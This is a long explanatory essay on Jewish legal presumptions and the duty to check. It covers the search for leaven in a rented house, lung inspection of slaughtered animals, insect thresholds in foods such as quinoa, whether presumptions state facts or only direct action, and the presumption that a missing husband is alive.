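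Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak replied with a baraita under which everyone is believed about the removal of leaven, even women, slaves and children. The Gemara first suggests that their word adds nothing because the house already counts as searched, since everyone is as careful about leaven as a *chaver* is about tithes. But then the baraita should have stated that all houses count as searched on the fourteenth. In Sefaria's text of the next page, the Gemara ends by applying the baraita to a house that the owner is known not to have searched, but that one of these people reports having searched. Their word is enough because the search is only a rabbinic duty, and under Torah law the owner need only renounce the leaven.

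That answer is consistent with a presumption that the owner searched but does not prove that presumption. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Iyun in Pesachim* nonetheless takes the conclusion to be that the tenant may assume the house was searched, unless he can ask the owner.

In the Gemara, "let him ask" is only an objection to the question. All Daf's *Tosfos DH Aba Kayam* shows that the Ri made it a duty. He reads the baraita as being about an owner who is in town. The tenant would have to ask the owner even though the house is presumed searched, but a child's report removes that duty.

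Tosafot then had to explain why nobody needs to ask a *chaver* whether he tithed the fruit he sends as a gift. They answer that he knows someone will eat the fruit, so he will have tithed it to keep that person from sin, whereas an unsearched house is less likely to cause a serious sin. Higher stakes can therefore make asking less necessary if they make the other person more careful.

Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of Chabad Hasidism, gave a different reason in Section 437 of his code. The house held leaven all year, so its prior status counts against the tenant. The tenant has only the behavioral presumption that Jews do their duty, and he should not use it to override the house's status when he can find out the truth. He must ask the landlord, the landlord's wife or anyone else in the household who is in town. If they are all away, he may rely on the presumption, but he must still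 renounce any leaven in the house to limit the harm if the landlord never searched.

This reason is narrower than the general principle, because it does not explain why one should check when the existing status is already favorable, as it is for a correctly slaughtered animal.

### Why only the lung

The Mishnah lists eighteen defects that make an animal a treifa. Most animals have none of them, and people may rely on that majority. The Gemara looks for a source for this rule in offerings that priests had to keep whole (Chullin 11a). One proposed proof is that priests could not cut up the head of a burnt offering, so they could not check the membrane around the brain for a hole. The Gemara replies, in Sefaria's translation, that a priest might split the head to look, provided the two sides stayed joined. With the Paschal lamb, whose bones nobody may break, he could burn through the skull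 with a hot coal. These replies leave open the possibility that people may follow a majority only when they cannot look.

Joseph Teomim, an eighteenth-century authority, asked why a slaughterer does not have to look for all eighteen defects. In Sefaria's *Peri Megadim on Yoreh De'ah, Introduction to Siman 39*, he answers that the duty to check depends on the effort involved. A presumption is enough when checking is burdensome, but when checking is easy, even a majority does not excuse a person from it. He thought no burden could be greater than searching a whole animal for tiny holes. The case of the rented house supports him, since the Gemara's question there is whether to burden the tenant.

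Karo's *Shulchan Aruch* requires inspecting only the lung. The inspector looks for adhesions, strands of tissue that join parts of the lung to each other or to the chest wall. Rashi thought an adhesion always means there is a hole in the lung. Tosafot thought an adhesion could form without a hole, but that some adhesions would eventually tear away and leave one.

Rashi and Ran explained that the lung is singled out for checking because defects are common there. Rabbenu Yonah, a thirteenth-century Spanish rabbi who taught Rashba, objected that people would then also have to test every lung for holes. He gave two other reasons. First, an adhesion is easy to see, so one buyer might find it after others had cooked meat from the same animal. Those others would have to throw away their food and break their dishes, and some might refuse. Second, the lung is in plain view once the animal is open,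 so not looking at it is like closing one's eyes to a prohibition.

If plain view is the reason, a person could eat from the animal before anyone opens it. Rashba accepted this in theory but wrote that eating early was not proper, because Jews customarily waited.

### When the lung is lost

*Does a Statistical Minority (Mi'ut) Matter?* (Stein Hain, 2025) shows that the *Shulchan Aruch* permits an animal's meat even if a dog runs off with the lung before anyone has examined it. Moses Isserles, the sixteenth-century Polish authority who added notes to the code, cites a stricter view and would permit the meat only to prevent a major loss, or if it came from a kid, a lamb or a wild animal, in which adhesions are uncommon.

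A Talmudic precedent for leniency involves a wolf that took a slaughtered animal's intestines and brought them back with holes. Rav Huna was not concerned that the wolf had bitten where there was already a hole (Chullin 9a).

The lenient ruling, which permits an animal whose lung was lost before inspection, makes more sense if the animal is already permitted and inspection is a separate duty that ends when it becomes impossible. If the animal's status were in doubt until inspection, losing the lung would make matters worse, because nobody could then settle the doubt. Sefaria's *Din im amrinan semoch mi'ut le-chazaka* cites the Shach, a seventeenth-century commentary on the code, as holding that everyone relies on the majority when the lung is lost, which would make the stricter practice a precaution.

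This could tempt a slaughterer to get rid of a lung he expects to be defective. Teomim compared anyone who throws the lung away on purpose to a person who deliberately mixes forbidden food into permitted food so that the forbidden food no longer counts, an act Jewish law penalizes.

### The common minority

Authorities who explain the lung inspection by frequency call such defects a common minority (*mi'ut ha-matzui*), meaning that they occur in less than half of cases but often enough to require checking.

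The other main example is insects, which the Torah forbids eating. The Gemara permits dates stored in jars after twelve months, because no boneless creature lives that long (Chullin 58b). Rashi thought the concern before then was about dates known to be infested, but most early authorities disagreed. According to Din Online's *Examining Food for Insects* (2024), Ran held that all the dates need checking even if only a minority are infested, as long as that minority is common.

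Checking a sample is not enough. Someone who had found no insects in some of his lentils or beans asked Rashba whether he could stop checking. Rashba said no, and pointed out that nobody inspects the lungs of a few animals and then relies on those results for the rest. Even if one bean in ten has an insect, a sample of ten beans will be clean about 35 percent of the time.

Authorities dispute how common a minority must be to require checking. Isaac ben Sheshet, a fourteenth-century Spanish authority known as Rivash, defined such a minority as close to half and regularly occurring. In *Mishkenot Yaakov*, the nineteenth-century rabbi Yaakov of Karlin set the threshold at about 10 percent by combining two passages in the Mishnah. Under the first, people check wine set aside as teruma three times a year in case it has turned to vinegar (Gittin 3:8). Under the second, the buyer of a wine cellar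 accepts up to ten souring barrels in a hundred (Bava Batra 6:2).

Neria Cohen (2023), in *Bedikat alim mi-tola'im*, reports two objections to this proof. Asher Weiss points out that souring wine is not yet vinegar, so the passages may be counting different things. Another writer suggests that the cellar was well kept, while the wine in the first passage may have been stored badly. The checks also take place when the weather changes and wine is most likely to spoil, so the risk then could be higher than the average.

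### Insects in quinoa

Yair Hoffman, an American rabbi, applied the competing definitions to quinoa after kosher agencies warned of booklice and mites in it. He cites Dovid Goldstein, an infestation expert in Brooklyn, who found infestation levels of 20 to 30 percent in the quinoa he examined. The figure comes from one inspector's experience, not a published survey.

| Authority | Which minority requires checking | Check this quinoa? |
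|---|---|---|
| Rivash, on the usual reading | Nearly half | No |
| Rivash, on another reading | More than a quarter | Possibly |
| *Mishkenot Yaakov* | At least 10% | Yes |
| *Beit Ephraim* | One that is certainly present | No |
| Shmuel Wosner | One that always accompanies the majority, not one that appears by chance | No |
| Yosef Shalom Elyashiv | At least 7%, or 5% to be strict | Yes |
| Chaim Pinchas Scheinberg and Pesach Eliyahu Falk | One that would not surprise people | Yes |

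*Beit Ephraim* is a collection of responsa from about the same period as *Mishkenot Yaakov*. The last four rabbis are recent authorities, and reports of their views sometimes differ. Cohen, for example, attributes a threshold of 5 percent to Wosner.

The result also depends on the unit counted. If, for example, one quinoa seed in 10,000 had an insect on it and the insects were spread at random, only 0.01 percent of seeds would be infested, but about 26 percent of 3,000-seed servings and 95 percent of 30,000-seed bags would be. Elyashiv counted by the unit sold when a person is buying and by the portion when he is eating. Cohen's teacher Ariel Elkobi would count only the insects left when the food reaches the home after an initial rinse, since counting in the field could mean checking every potato.

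Rabbenu Yonah's explanation of the lung inspection could exempt people from checking for tiny insects at all, because someone who misses an insect that is hard to see has not closed his eyes to it. Yitzchak Dvir rejects this in *Chiyuv iyun bi-vedikat charakim*. He cites *Kaf HaChaim*, a modern commentary on the code, which warns that a worm in a fig can look like chaff and that people must check very carefully. Dvir also infers from the Mishnah's mention of ten wormy figs in a hundred that people must check for hidden insects even when most of the fruit is clean. His evidence about practice is strong, but the Mishnah's figure is weaker evidence of how many figs were wormy, because it sets how many a buyer must accept.

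### Torah law, rabbinic law or custom

Teomim held that the lung inspection is rabbinic. His most direct evidence is that the Jerusalem Talmud describes it that way. He also argued from milk, which people drink although nobody can examine the lungs of a living cow, and from the red heifer, which priests burned whole to make ashes for purification. These two cases are weaker evidence, because they may show only that the Torah does not require an impossible inspection.

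Maimonides wrote that the Gemara seems to permit the meat without an inspection, and he described looking for adhesions as a widespread custom. Hoffman reads the Shach as saying that the duty to check for a common minority in general is rabbinic, and *Pri To'ar*, an eighteenth-century commentary, as saying that it is Torah law.

Cohen reports two arguments that the duty to check is only rabbinic, even when most of a crop is infested. One is that a person eating lettuce wants only the lettuce, so he does not count as performing an act of eating insects. The other is that an insect that takes great effort to find counts as part of a mixture, and under Torah law the larger permitted part outweighs it. *Yeshuot Yaakov*, a nineteenth-century commentary, disagreed with the second argument, holding that an insect is not part of a mixture if even one person in the world could pick it out.

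### How much checking is enough

People could never rely on a presumption if they had to rule out every possible error, which the standard in *Yeshuot Yaakov* comes close to requiring. The Mishnah in *Tractate Pesachim* that dismisses the worry about the weasel also requires no search of places where nobody brings leaven. Teomim limits the duty to check by the effort involved, but that effort depends on the tools people have, so a cheap lamp or magnifier could create a duty where there was none. Cohen answers that the Torah was not given to angels and that its prohibitions depend on what people ordinarily see.

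A simple calculation can make the limit more precise, although it is a modern gloss and not a rabbinic doctrine. Checking is worthwhile when its burden is less than the chance of error times the harm an error would do. Suppose the burden of checking is 1 unit and an error does 50 units of harm. Checking is then worthwhile if the defect rate is above 2 percent. At 10 percent, the expected harm from not checking is 5 units, while at 1 percent it is 0.5.

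The same calculation applies to the rented house. If there is a 1 percent chance that the owner did not search, the expected harm is again 0.5. If the burden of asking him is 0.1, the tenant should ask. If the owner is away and the burden of searching would be 1, the tenant should rely on the presumption.

Each threshold for checking would imply how bad an error is compared with the trouble of checking. A threshold near one half makes sense if an error is about twice as bad, one of 10 percent if it is ten times as bad, and one of 5 percent if it is twenty times as bad. However, none of these authorities argues this way.

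The calculation assumes that a check finds every defect. If a check finds only half of them, the break-even rate doubles to 4 percent. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of repeated checks. For example, measuring a mikveh often limits how many immersions come into doubt if it is later found to have too little water.

People can also decline to eat the food. *Pele Yoetz*, a nineteenth-century ethical work that Dvir quotes, mentions reports of worms in berries that no inspection can find, and advises God-fearing people not to eat the berries. Discarding a whole animal costs far more than giving up berries, which may be why Isserles permitted an animal with a lost lung when the loss would be large.

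## Whether the presumption states a fact or only directs action

Later authorities disagree about what people may claim to know when they cannot check and must rely on a presumption. In the case of the drained pool, the priest who immersed on Thursday counts as pure because the pool was full on Monday. On one view, the presumption is a clarification (*birur*), which establishes that the pool was full on Thursday, at least for legal purposes. On the other view, it is a rule of action (*hanhaga*), which lets the priest eat teruma though the water level remains unknown. Koppel's ranking, which puts prior status among the defaults, treats it as a rule of action.

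The two views give the same ruling on a single question; the priest, for example, eats either way. They differ when one unknown fact bears on two questions. If the presumption clarifies the fact, the two answers must be consistent. If it only directs action, a court can decide each question by its own rule, even if the answers cannot both be true.

Yeshivat Har Etzion finds this disagreement in a dispute about an animal whose slaughter may have been invalid (Chullin 9a). The animal was forbidden as food while it lived, so nobody may eat it now. If the slaughter was invalid, the carcass is also a *neveila*, which makes people who touch it impure. An anonymous baraita treats the carcass as a *neveila* in every respect. Rabbi Elazar, son of Rabbi Yannai, forbids the meat but considers the carcass pure. He keeps both of the statuses the animal had while alive, when it was forbidden as food but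 not impure. Half of his ruling must be wrong about the facts, because a valid slaughter would have made the meat permitted and an invalid one would have made the carcass impure.

### Two men on two paths

The best-known pair of conflicting rulings is in Mishnah Taharot 5:5. One of two paths is impure, and nobody knows which. Two men each walk down a different path and then prepare pure food. Rabbi Yehuda rules that if each man asks about himself separately, both are pure, but if they ask together, both are impure. Rabbi Yose rules that they are impure in either case.

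According to Bartenura's commentary in *Mishnayos Taharos Perek 5 Mishnah 5*, Rabbi Yehuda and Rabbi Yose agree that men who come one after the other are pure and that men who come together are impure, because a court cannot tell two people "you are pure" when one of them certainly is not. They disagree only about a man who comes alone and asks about himself and his friend. Rabbi Yehuda treats this as two separate questions and Rabbi Yose as a joint one, and the law follows Rabbi Yose. Maimonides rules the same way in Sefaria's text of his code, and adds that when the men ask together, their food must be burned.

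The answer therefore depends on how the question reaches the court, although nobody has learned anything new about the paths. Whether the court calls both men pure or both impure, it is wrong about one of them, so neither answer is more accurate. When the court rules on the men separately, its rulings are hard to regard as findings of fact, since a judge who gives the second knows that one of the two is false.

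The Gemara compares a case about leaven to the case of the two paths (Pesachim 10a). In the passage quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Pesachim 10*, a pile of leaven lies in front of two houses that people have already searched, and a mouse carries a piece into one of them, but nobody knows which. By this comparison, householders who ask separately need not search again, but if they ask together, both must search. Torah In Motion's *Pesachim 9a* draws the lesson that Jewish law does not always reflect absolute truth but is true to its own system.

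The ruling for men who ask together limits that lesson. If truth did not matter at all, the court could tell both men to act as if they were pure. It refuses because they cannot both be pure.

The limit also applies to one man who walks both paths. Mishnah Yomit's *Shnei Shvilin* describes a man who walks down one path, touches pure food, purifies himself, and then walks down the other path and touches more. If people ate the first batch before his second walk, everything is pure, because each walk can be judged independently. In *Mishnayos Taharos Perek 5 Mishnah 3*, Bartenura allows both batches to count as pure only if the first no longer exists. If it still exists, he treats the two walks like a joint question, even though they happened one after the other.

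The case of the two paths is weaker evidence about prior status than it first appears. Bartenura mentions, when explaining the case of one man, that each of two separate walkers keeps his presumption of purity. But he explains the case of two men by the rule that a doubtful impurity in a public place is pure. If that rule is enough by itself, the case shows only that some rules of doubt can produce conflicting answers.

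### The animal that was half forbidden

A dispute from seventeenth-century Europe raises the problem for a single animal. In Avraham's account, someone slaughtered seven animals and later found that one had a perforated stomach, which made it a treifa. By then the animals had been cut up and their parts mixed together, and one piece had been sold while everyone still presumed that all the meat was permitted. The dispute was over what to do with the rest of the animal that piece came from.

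Two familiar rules point in opposite directions. A piece that has left the group follows the majority, like meat found in the street, and six of the seven animals were kosher. A piece that is still in its place counts as an even doubt, like meat bought in one of the ten shops. Three opinions resulted:

| Opinion | The piece already sold | The rest of the same animal |
|---|---|---|
| The Taz | Permitted | Permitted |
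| His opponents | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| *Pri Chadash* | Permitted | Forbidden |

The Taz, a leading Polish authority of the time, and his opponents agreed that an animal cannot be a treifa in one half and kosher in the other. They disagreed about which piece should determine the status of the whole animal. The Taz started from the piece that had been sold, while his opponents started from the meat that remained and would have forbidden the sold piece as well, even if nobody could find it any more.

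*Pri Chadash*, a commentary on Karo's code from later in the century, strongly rejects both opinions. It applies each rule to the piece it fits and accepts the result. That result makes sense if the rules only direct how people treat the meat in front of them. It cannot describe the animal, because the chance that the animal was kosher is six in seven for both pieces, and either both are kosher or neither is.

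Aryeh Leib Heller, in *Shev Shemateta*, explained why *Pri Chadash* would still not rule differently on a mikveh and the person who immersed in it. The person's status is in doubt only because the pool's is, so a ruling on the pool settles both. The status of both parts of the animal depends on whether it was a treifa, but one part's prohibition is not the reason for the other's. On this explanation, a court's rulings have to be consistent only where one is the reason for the other.

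Heller then rejected the position he had just explained. He held that the whole animal should be permitted, based on a passage about a mother and her daughter.

### The mother and her daughter

In the Mishnah at Ketubot 13a, people see an unmarried woman with a man and ask her who he is. She answers that he is a certain priest. If he was a mamzer, for example, she may no longer marry a priest. Rabban Gamliel and Rabbi Eliezer believe her. Rabbi Yehoshua does not, and presumes the worst until she brings proof. They disagree in the same way about a woman who is already pregnant.

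If the woman has a daughter, the question of whether she may marry a priest arises for the daughter too. In the *Babylonian Talmud*, Rabbi Yochanan holds that whoever considers the mother fit also considers the daughter fit, but Rabbi Elazar holds that even those who accept the mother reject the daughter. Rabba explains that the mother has a presumption of fitness and the daughter does not, because the daughter's status has been in doubt since birth and she has no earlier status to continue.

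Rabbi Elazar objected to Rabbi Yochanan from a baraita in which everyone agrees that such a child is a *shetuki*, a person whose father is unknown. The Gemara answers that a *shetuki* can still be fit. In a case Samuel described, one of ten priests standing together leaves and fathers a child. Nobody knows which priest is the father, so the child has no priestly rights, but there is nothing wrong with the child's lineage.

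Rabbi Elazar's two rulings also cannot both be true, since a man who would disqualify the daughter would also disqualify the mother. Yeshivat Har Etzion explains the dispute by the two views of the presumption. If the presumption supplies a "virtual set of facts," the unknown man counts as fit, and so does his daughter. If it only preserves the mother's earlier right to marry a priest, it leaves the man's identity open and doesn't establish that the daughter is fit.

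In practice the law treats both women as fit, although only the mother has a presumption, and Heller built his argument on this. Each woman's status depends on who the man was, and the daughter's does not derive from her mother's. In the same way, the status of both parts of the animal depends on whether it was a treifa. Heller concluded that once a court relies on a presumption to answer one question, it may not contradict that answer in another question that depends on the same fact. Avraham notes that Heller took a different position elsewhere in the same book.

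Shimon Shkop accepted the ruling but not the reason for it. In *Sha'arei Yosher*, he argued that a presumption about one question does not settle the underlying doubt for another question that has no presumption of its own. He thought the daughter does have one, because she was born from her mother and the law therefore treats her as if she had shared her mother's fitness before the doubtful act. Without this connection, he would have accepted the mother and rejected the daughter.

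His proof is a case in Ketubot 26b about a priest's son whose mother may have been divorced, which would make the son unfit for the priesthood. The son counts as fit because of his father's presumption. The father would remain a fit priest whether or not the mother was divorced, so rejecting the son would not contradict any ruling about the father. The wish for consistency therefore cannot explain why the court accepts the son. This is a good reply to Heller because it shows that a child can benefit from a parent's presumption even when there is no contradiction to avoid, but it does not show that courts are free to contradict themselves.

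### Other explanations of the daughter's fitness

Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Ha-makhshir Ba, Makhshir Be-vita* collects several other reasons the early authorities give for accepting the daughter, some of them close to Shkop's. The Ra'a, a medieval authority, relied on the principle that a fetus is part of its mother's body. Tosafot can be read as holding that a sound family passes its presumption on to its children. Elchonon Wasserman suggested that a father's status includes the presumption that his son is like him, so disqualifying the son would change something about the father. If he is right, Shkop's case of the priest's son does involve a possible conflict with the father's status.

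Other commentators explain the case in ways that make it irrelevant to the debate. The Rosh thought that, for Rabbi Yochanan, the mother's definite statement is enough for the daughter without any presumption. Rashi may have understood the mother's fitness as a presumption about her character, that a decent woman would not have slept with a man forbidden to her. That would be evidence about who the man was, so it would apply to the daughter as well. Avraham reports that most commentators nonetheless take the mother's fitness as a prior status, as Heller and Shkop do.

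Rashi's view is clearer in the case of Yannai, a Hasmonean king who was also high priest (Kiddushin 66a). There was a rumor that enemies had captured his mother. The law assumes that captors rape a captive woman, which would have made her unfit to marry a priest and her son unfit to serve as one. Two pairs of witnesses contradicted each other about whether she had been captured. Commentators asked why Yannai could not rely on his mother's earlier status. Rashi answered that she had never come to court to have her own status decided. If the court had accepted her, it would have had to accept him too.

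The Tosefot Ha-Rosh, the Rosh's notes on the Talmud, object that a mother cannot be fit while her child is not, whether or not she comes to court. Yeshivat Har Etzion suggests that for Rashi a presumption is a decision a court makes when a question comes before it, not something that takes effect automatically. This resembles the case of the two paths, where the answer also depends on who asks. But once the court has made the decision, Rashi extends it to the child, as Heller would.

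The Talmud discusses the widow of a man who may have been a disqualified priest. If he was disqualified, neither she nor their daughter may marry a priest. Tosafot hold that even the authority who permits the widow forbids the daughter, while Ritva permits the daughter too. There are two doubts about whether either woman is forbidden, which would normally be enough to permit both. Tosafot explain that the rabbis set a higher standard for the daughter because she has no presumption of fitness. On Tosafot's account, the rabbis were prepared to rule differently for a mother and daughter on the same facts. They declined to rely on a lenient argument for the daughter as a precaution, without finding that her father was disqualified.

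### When the law itself is in doubt

*Mishneh LaMelekh* and Akiva Eiger refuse to use the presumption for doubts about the law itself. Avraham offers several explanations, which have different consequences for the view that the presumption states a fact and the view that it only directs action.

If a court uses the presumption to settle a disputed point of law, the same question will come up again in cases where no presumption applies, and the court will then decide it the other way. Suppose everyone knows who the man in Ketubot was, but authorities disagree about whether a man of his kind disqualifies a woman. A court that used the presumption would let the mother marry a priest. If the daughter has no presumption of her own, the strict rule for doubts in Torah law would forbid her to marry one. The court would be applying two opposite laws about the same man. When the man is unknown, the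 two rulings may also differ, but they concern an event that nobody can reconstruct.

Another explanation comes from the Talmudic saying that both sides of a dispute among the Sages are "the words of the living God." If both opinions are true, there is no single correct answer for the presumption to establish.

Both explanations assume that a presumption is supposed to settle the doubt, at least in law. Someone who agrees with *Pri Chadash* would have little reason to accept them. If conflicting instructions about one animal are acceptable, they should also be acceptable about one unsettled law, and the man who was pure yesterday could stay pure until the authorities agree. Avraham therefore expects *Pri Chadash* to apply the presumption to legal doubts as well.

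The refusal of *Mishneh LaMelekh* gives some support to the view that the presumption clarifies, but a defender of the other view can also explain it by saying that the law was already unsettled before the case arose. If the doubt itself continues, even a pure rule of action leads back to the ordinary rules of doubt.

### How far apart the positions are

Avraham argues that Heller cannot have meant that the past is good evidence about later events, though his view may sound that way. Heller discusses majority and prior status together, although a majority can be evidence and prior status, on Avraham's account, is not. Heller also explains why one kind of contradiction might be tolerable and another not, which would be strange if every presumption were a claim about the facts.

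Avraham suggests that Heller might still have wanted consistent rulings because contradictory ones could make the court look ridiculous, or because a ruling should at least have a chance of being true. In an earlier book, Avraham raised a third possibility, that God keeps people from going wrong when they follow the presumption, so they may rely on it as if it were proof.

The second reason is limited because, when the odds are even, consistency gives each ruling a chance of being entirely right but does not reduce the number of mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases like the one in Ketubot, the man was fit in 50. If the courts accept every mother and every daughter, they are wrong about both women in the other 50 cases, for a total of 100 mistakes. If they accept every mother and reject every daughter, they are wrong about one woman in each case, which is also 100 mistakes.

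Shkop does not allow every contradiction. He agrees with Heller about the pool and the person who immersed in it, so they disagree only about questions that share a cause but do not depend on each other.

| Case | What connects the two questions | Heller | Shkop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikveh and bather | The bather's status follows from the pool's | Same result | Same result |
| Mother and daughter | Both depend on who the man was | Same result, to avoid a contradiction | Same result, because the daughter shares her mother's presumption |
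| Two parts of one animal | Both depend on whether it was a treifa | Same result | Results may differ |

The case of the two paths is like that of the animal, since both men's statuses depend on which path was impure. It is awkward for Heller because the court gives conflicting rulings whenever the men ask separately. He could answer that each ruling might be true taken alone, and that only a joint ruling could not be. But then it is unclear why a court could not also permit the sold piece to its buyer and later forbid the rest of the animal to the butcher. If the buyer has already eaten his piece, the animal case looks even more like that of the man whose first batch of food is gone.

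The early authorities also don't divide neatly between the labels. As Yeshivat Har Etzion points out, Rashi carries a presumption over from one prohibition to another even though the facts behind them differ, which fits the view that only the verdict continues. Yet when there are questions about both a mother and her child, Rashi lets the answer to one decide the other, as one would expect if the presumption clarified the facts.

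Tosafot's ruling about milk fits the view that only the verdict continues. When someone discovers that a cow is a treifa, the milk he drew from it earlier is in doubt. Rabbis assumed that a treifa cannot live more than a year, so the cow must have been sound a year ago, and one could presume that it stayed sound until after the milking. Tosafot refused to presume this because nobody had examined the cow back then or ruled that it was sound, so there was no verdict to continue. If only the facts mattered, the cow's soundness a year ago would have been enough to start the presumption.

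## Missing persons and the presumption of life

The eighteenth-century commentary *Penei Yehoshua* treats the presumption that an absent man is still alive as an inferior one because everyone eventually dies, whereas a pool can stay full indefinitely. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion, many later authorities disagree and give the presumption full force over a short period. One of them seems to count a couple of months as short.

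Besides the get and the teruma of the priest's wife, the Mishnah applies this presumption to a sin offering sent from abroad, which priests may not offer if its owner has died (Gittin 28a).

### The old and the dying

Rava limited the rule about the get. An agent may presume that the husband is alive if he was sick, because most sick people recover, or if he was old but under eighty. The agent may not presume this if the husband had reached eighty, or if he was already dying, because most dying people die. The age comes from Psalm 90:10, which gives eighty as the span of a strong man's life.

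Abaye challenged Rava with a baraita in which the agent delivers the get even if the husband was a hundred years old. The Gemara first accepts this refutation as conclusive, then offers a defense of Rava's position. According to the translation in Hadran's *Gittin 28*, a man who reaches an exceptional age no longer falls under the general presumptions, so the ruling about him does not settle the case of a man of eighty.

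Dafyomi.co.il's *A Get Sent by Someone Prone to Die* traces the later rulings. Maimonides set no age limit. Others kept one for men between eighty and a hundred, and Rashi thought a man was already exceptional at ninety. Karo's code gives the lenient view first, then the stricter one. It also keeps Rava's limit for the dying, under which an agent should not deliver a dying man's get. If he does, the wife is only doubtfully divorced, because a get cannot take effect after the husband's death. Isserles adds an opinion that applies the same rule to a man with a fatal wound.

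A majority explains the rule about the dying but not the age limit. Recent official life tables for the United States and the United Kingdom put a man's chance of dying within a year at roughly 6 percent at age 80, 16 percent at 90 and 36 percent at 100. If the risk is the same throughout the year, a man of 80 has about a 98.5 percent chance of surviving three months (the fourth root of 0.94).

| Age when last seen | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of being alive after three months |
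|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6% | 98.5% |
| 90 | 16% | 96% |
| 100 | 36% | 89% |

Even if the risk of death at eighty was twice as high in Rava's time, about 97 percent of such husbands would still have been alive after three months. Rava may have been worried about a minority of cases, but the modern three-month risk of 1.5 percent is well below the thresholds that later authorities proposed for a common minority. At modern rates, the risk would take about ten months to reach 5 percent.

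The figures are also evidence against the answer that the Gemara offers on Rava's behalf. The Steinsaltz Center explains this answer by counting a man who has outlived the average among the long-lived, whose death nobody can assume is imminent. Most men of a hundred survive three months, but their risk of dying in that time is about seven times that of a man of eighty. If age is a reason for caution at eighty, it is a stronger reason at a hundred. Maimonides' rule fits the figures better because it depends on whether the man is dying, not on his age.

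### A get that takes effect an hour before death

Another baraita seems to contradict the Mishnah, which lets a priest's wife go on eating teruma while her husband is overseas. In the baraita, a priest gives his wife a get that takes effect one hour before he dies. If she comes from a non-priestly family, she loses her right to teruma when the divorce takes effect. The baraita forbids her to eat teruma from the moment she receives the get, since he could die within the hour.

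Abaye first objected to Rabba that the baraita contradicts the rule about the get. Rabba answered that the wife can eat ordinary food instead of teruma, but there is no such alternative for the get. If agents had to worry that the husband had died, nobody could divorce his wife through an agent, and Rashi adds that the women would all remain chained.

This answer does not resolve the contradiction within the law of teruma, where the Mishnah permits relying on the presumption of life even though ordinary food is available. The Gemara later explains why the Mishnah needed all three of its cases. If it had taught only the case of the get, people might have concluded that they could rely on the presumption only when they had no choice. They might have explained the teruma ruling the same way, because a wife sometimes has nothing else to eat. The sin offering shows that the presumption applies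 even when a mistake would bring an unfit bird into the Temple. Having no alternative may strengthen the case for relying on the presumption, but the Mishnah does not make it a condition.

Rav Adda, son of Rav Yitzchak, proposed that the wife with the conditional get is different because she is certain to become forbidden for an hour. Rav Pappa objected that she might die before her husband, in which case the get would never take effect.

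Abaye then attributed the two rulings to different rabbis, citing a dispute about wine bought from Samaritans, who were presumed not to have tithed it. Rabbi Meir lets someone who buys 100 measures start drinking once he declares that two measures he will separate later are teruma and that others are tithes. Rabbi Yehuda forbids this because the wineskin might burst before the buyer separates anything. Abaye inferred that Rabbi Yehuda would also worry about the husband's death. Taken literally, this would stop a priest's wife from eating teruma as soon as her husband left the house, so Tosafot limit Rabbi Yehuda's worry to long absences.

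Rava distinguished the cases differently. "We are not concerned that perhaps he has already died," he said, but we are concerned that he will die. For the traveler's wife, the only question is whether her husband has already died, while for the wife with the conditional get, it is whether he will die.

The wineskin case is a problem for this distinction, because bursting is also a future event and Rabbi Meir does not worry about it. One rabbi replied that the buyer can give the skin to a watchman. Rav Mesharshiya answered that the watchman may be careless and would need a guarantor himself. Rava then revised his position to say that all the rabbis agree there is no need to fear that an absent man has already died, but they disagree about whether to fear that he will die.

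Later authorities explained the difference between past and future in several ways. Rabbenu Crescas, a medieval commentator, argued that no presumption can stand against a death that is certain to come. A related explanation is that the presumption can help decide whether a change has happened, but not when it happens. On this view, it cannot settle when a person will die, just as it cannot settle when a mikveh became short of water.

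Menachem of Joigny, a medieval French authority, applied Rava's distinction to a change that might never happen. A father has the power to betroth his young daughter. If he goes abroad, Menachem forbids her to marry while he is away, because he may betroth her to someone else. Since he may never do so, the distinction cannot depend on the change being certain.

Ezekiel Landau, who wrote *Noda Bi-Yehuda* in the eighteenth century, concluded that a presumption can establish how things are now but cannot predict how they will be. He used this to explain the law for a woman on the day her period is due. On one view, Torah law treats food she touches that day as pure, because its purity depends on whether she is bleeding when she touches it. But the Torah forbids intercourse that day, because she might begin to bleed during it.

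Landau's explanation covers more cases than the others, but it does not fully distinguish the traveler's wife from the wife with the conditional get. A woman who keeps eating teruma for decades without news of her husband will probably eat some after he has died, even though each time the only question is whether he is alive now. Limiting the presumption to short absences would solve this problem, and Tosafot read Rabbi Yehuda's opinion as limiting it in this way.

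### When danger weakens the presumption

In the next Mishnah, Rabbi Elazar ben Perata presumed that people in a besieged town, on a ship in a storm or on trial for their lives were still alive. If the town had fallen, the ship was lost or the court was leading the defendant out to execution, he applied the strict rules for both the living and the dead.

Suppose a ship goes down with two husbands on board. One is a priest whose wife comes from a non-priestly family, so she may eat teruma only if he is alive. The other is not a priest, but his wife is a priest's daughter, and if they have no children she may eat teruma again only if he is dead. The rabbis forbid both women to eat it, treating the first man as dead and the second as alive, although they have the same information about both men.

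Rabbis also discussed whether a man sentenced to death could be presumed alive. In one version, Rav Yosef allowed this presumption only if a Jewish court had sentenced him, because it might still hear new evidence in his favor. He treated a man condemned by a non-Jewish court as dead. Abaye objected that non-Jewish courts took bribes, and Rav Yosef replied that they did not take them after sealing the verdict. In another version in the Gemara, Rav Yosef ruled the opposite way about the two courts.

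Courts do not put a captive's relative in charge of the captive's estate if the heir is a minor, because the captive may have died and the property may now belong to the child. Nahmanides thought courts should generally avoid acting on the presumption of life, except in divorce. Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century Austrian authority, held that the presumption normally applies and that this rule is only a rabbinic precaution to protect orphans' property.

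### The wife who remains bound

When an agent delivers a childless man's get, the presumption that he is still alive can free his wife from the levirate bond, but it also bars her, as a divorced woman, from marrying a priest. The bond still has practical effects. VINnews' *14 war widows perform halachically necessary but unpleasant chalitza ceremony* (2024) reported rabbinical court figures on widows of men killed in the war that began in October 2023 who needed chalitza before they could remarry.

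A husband who disappears is presumed alive, so his wife remains married unless he left her a get. Even if he is very likely dead, she may not be free to remarry. The main Talmudic case concerns a man who falls into water and does not come up (Yevamot 121a). Rabbi Meir forbids his wife to remarry, however large or small the body of water. The Sages permit it if the water has visible shores, which Abaye defines as shores an observer can see in all four directions, because anyone who climbed out would have been seen. If the shores are not all visible, he may have climbed out unseen.

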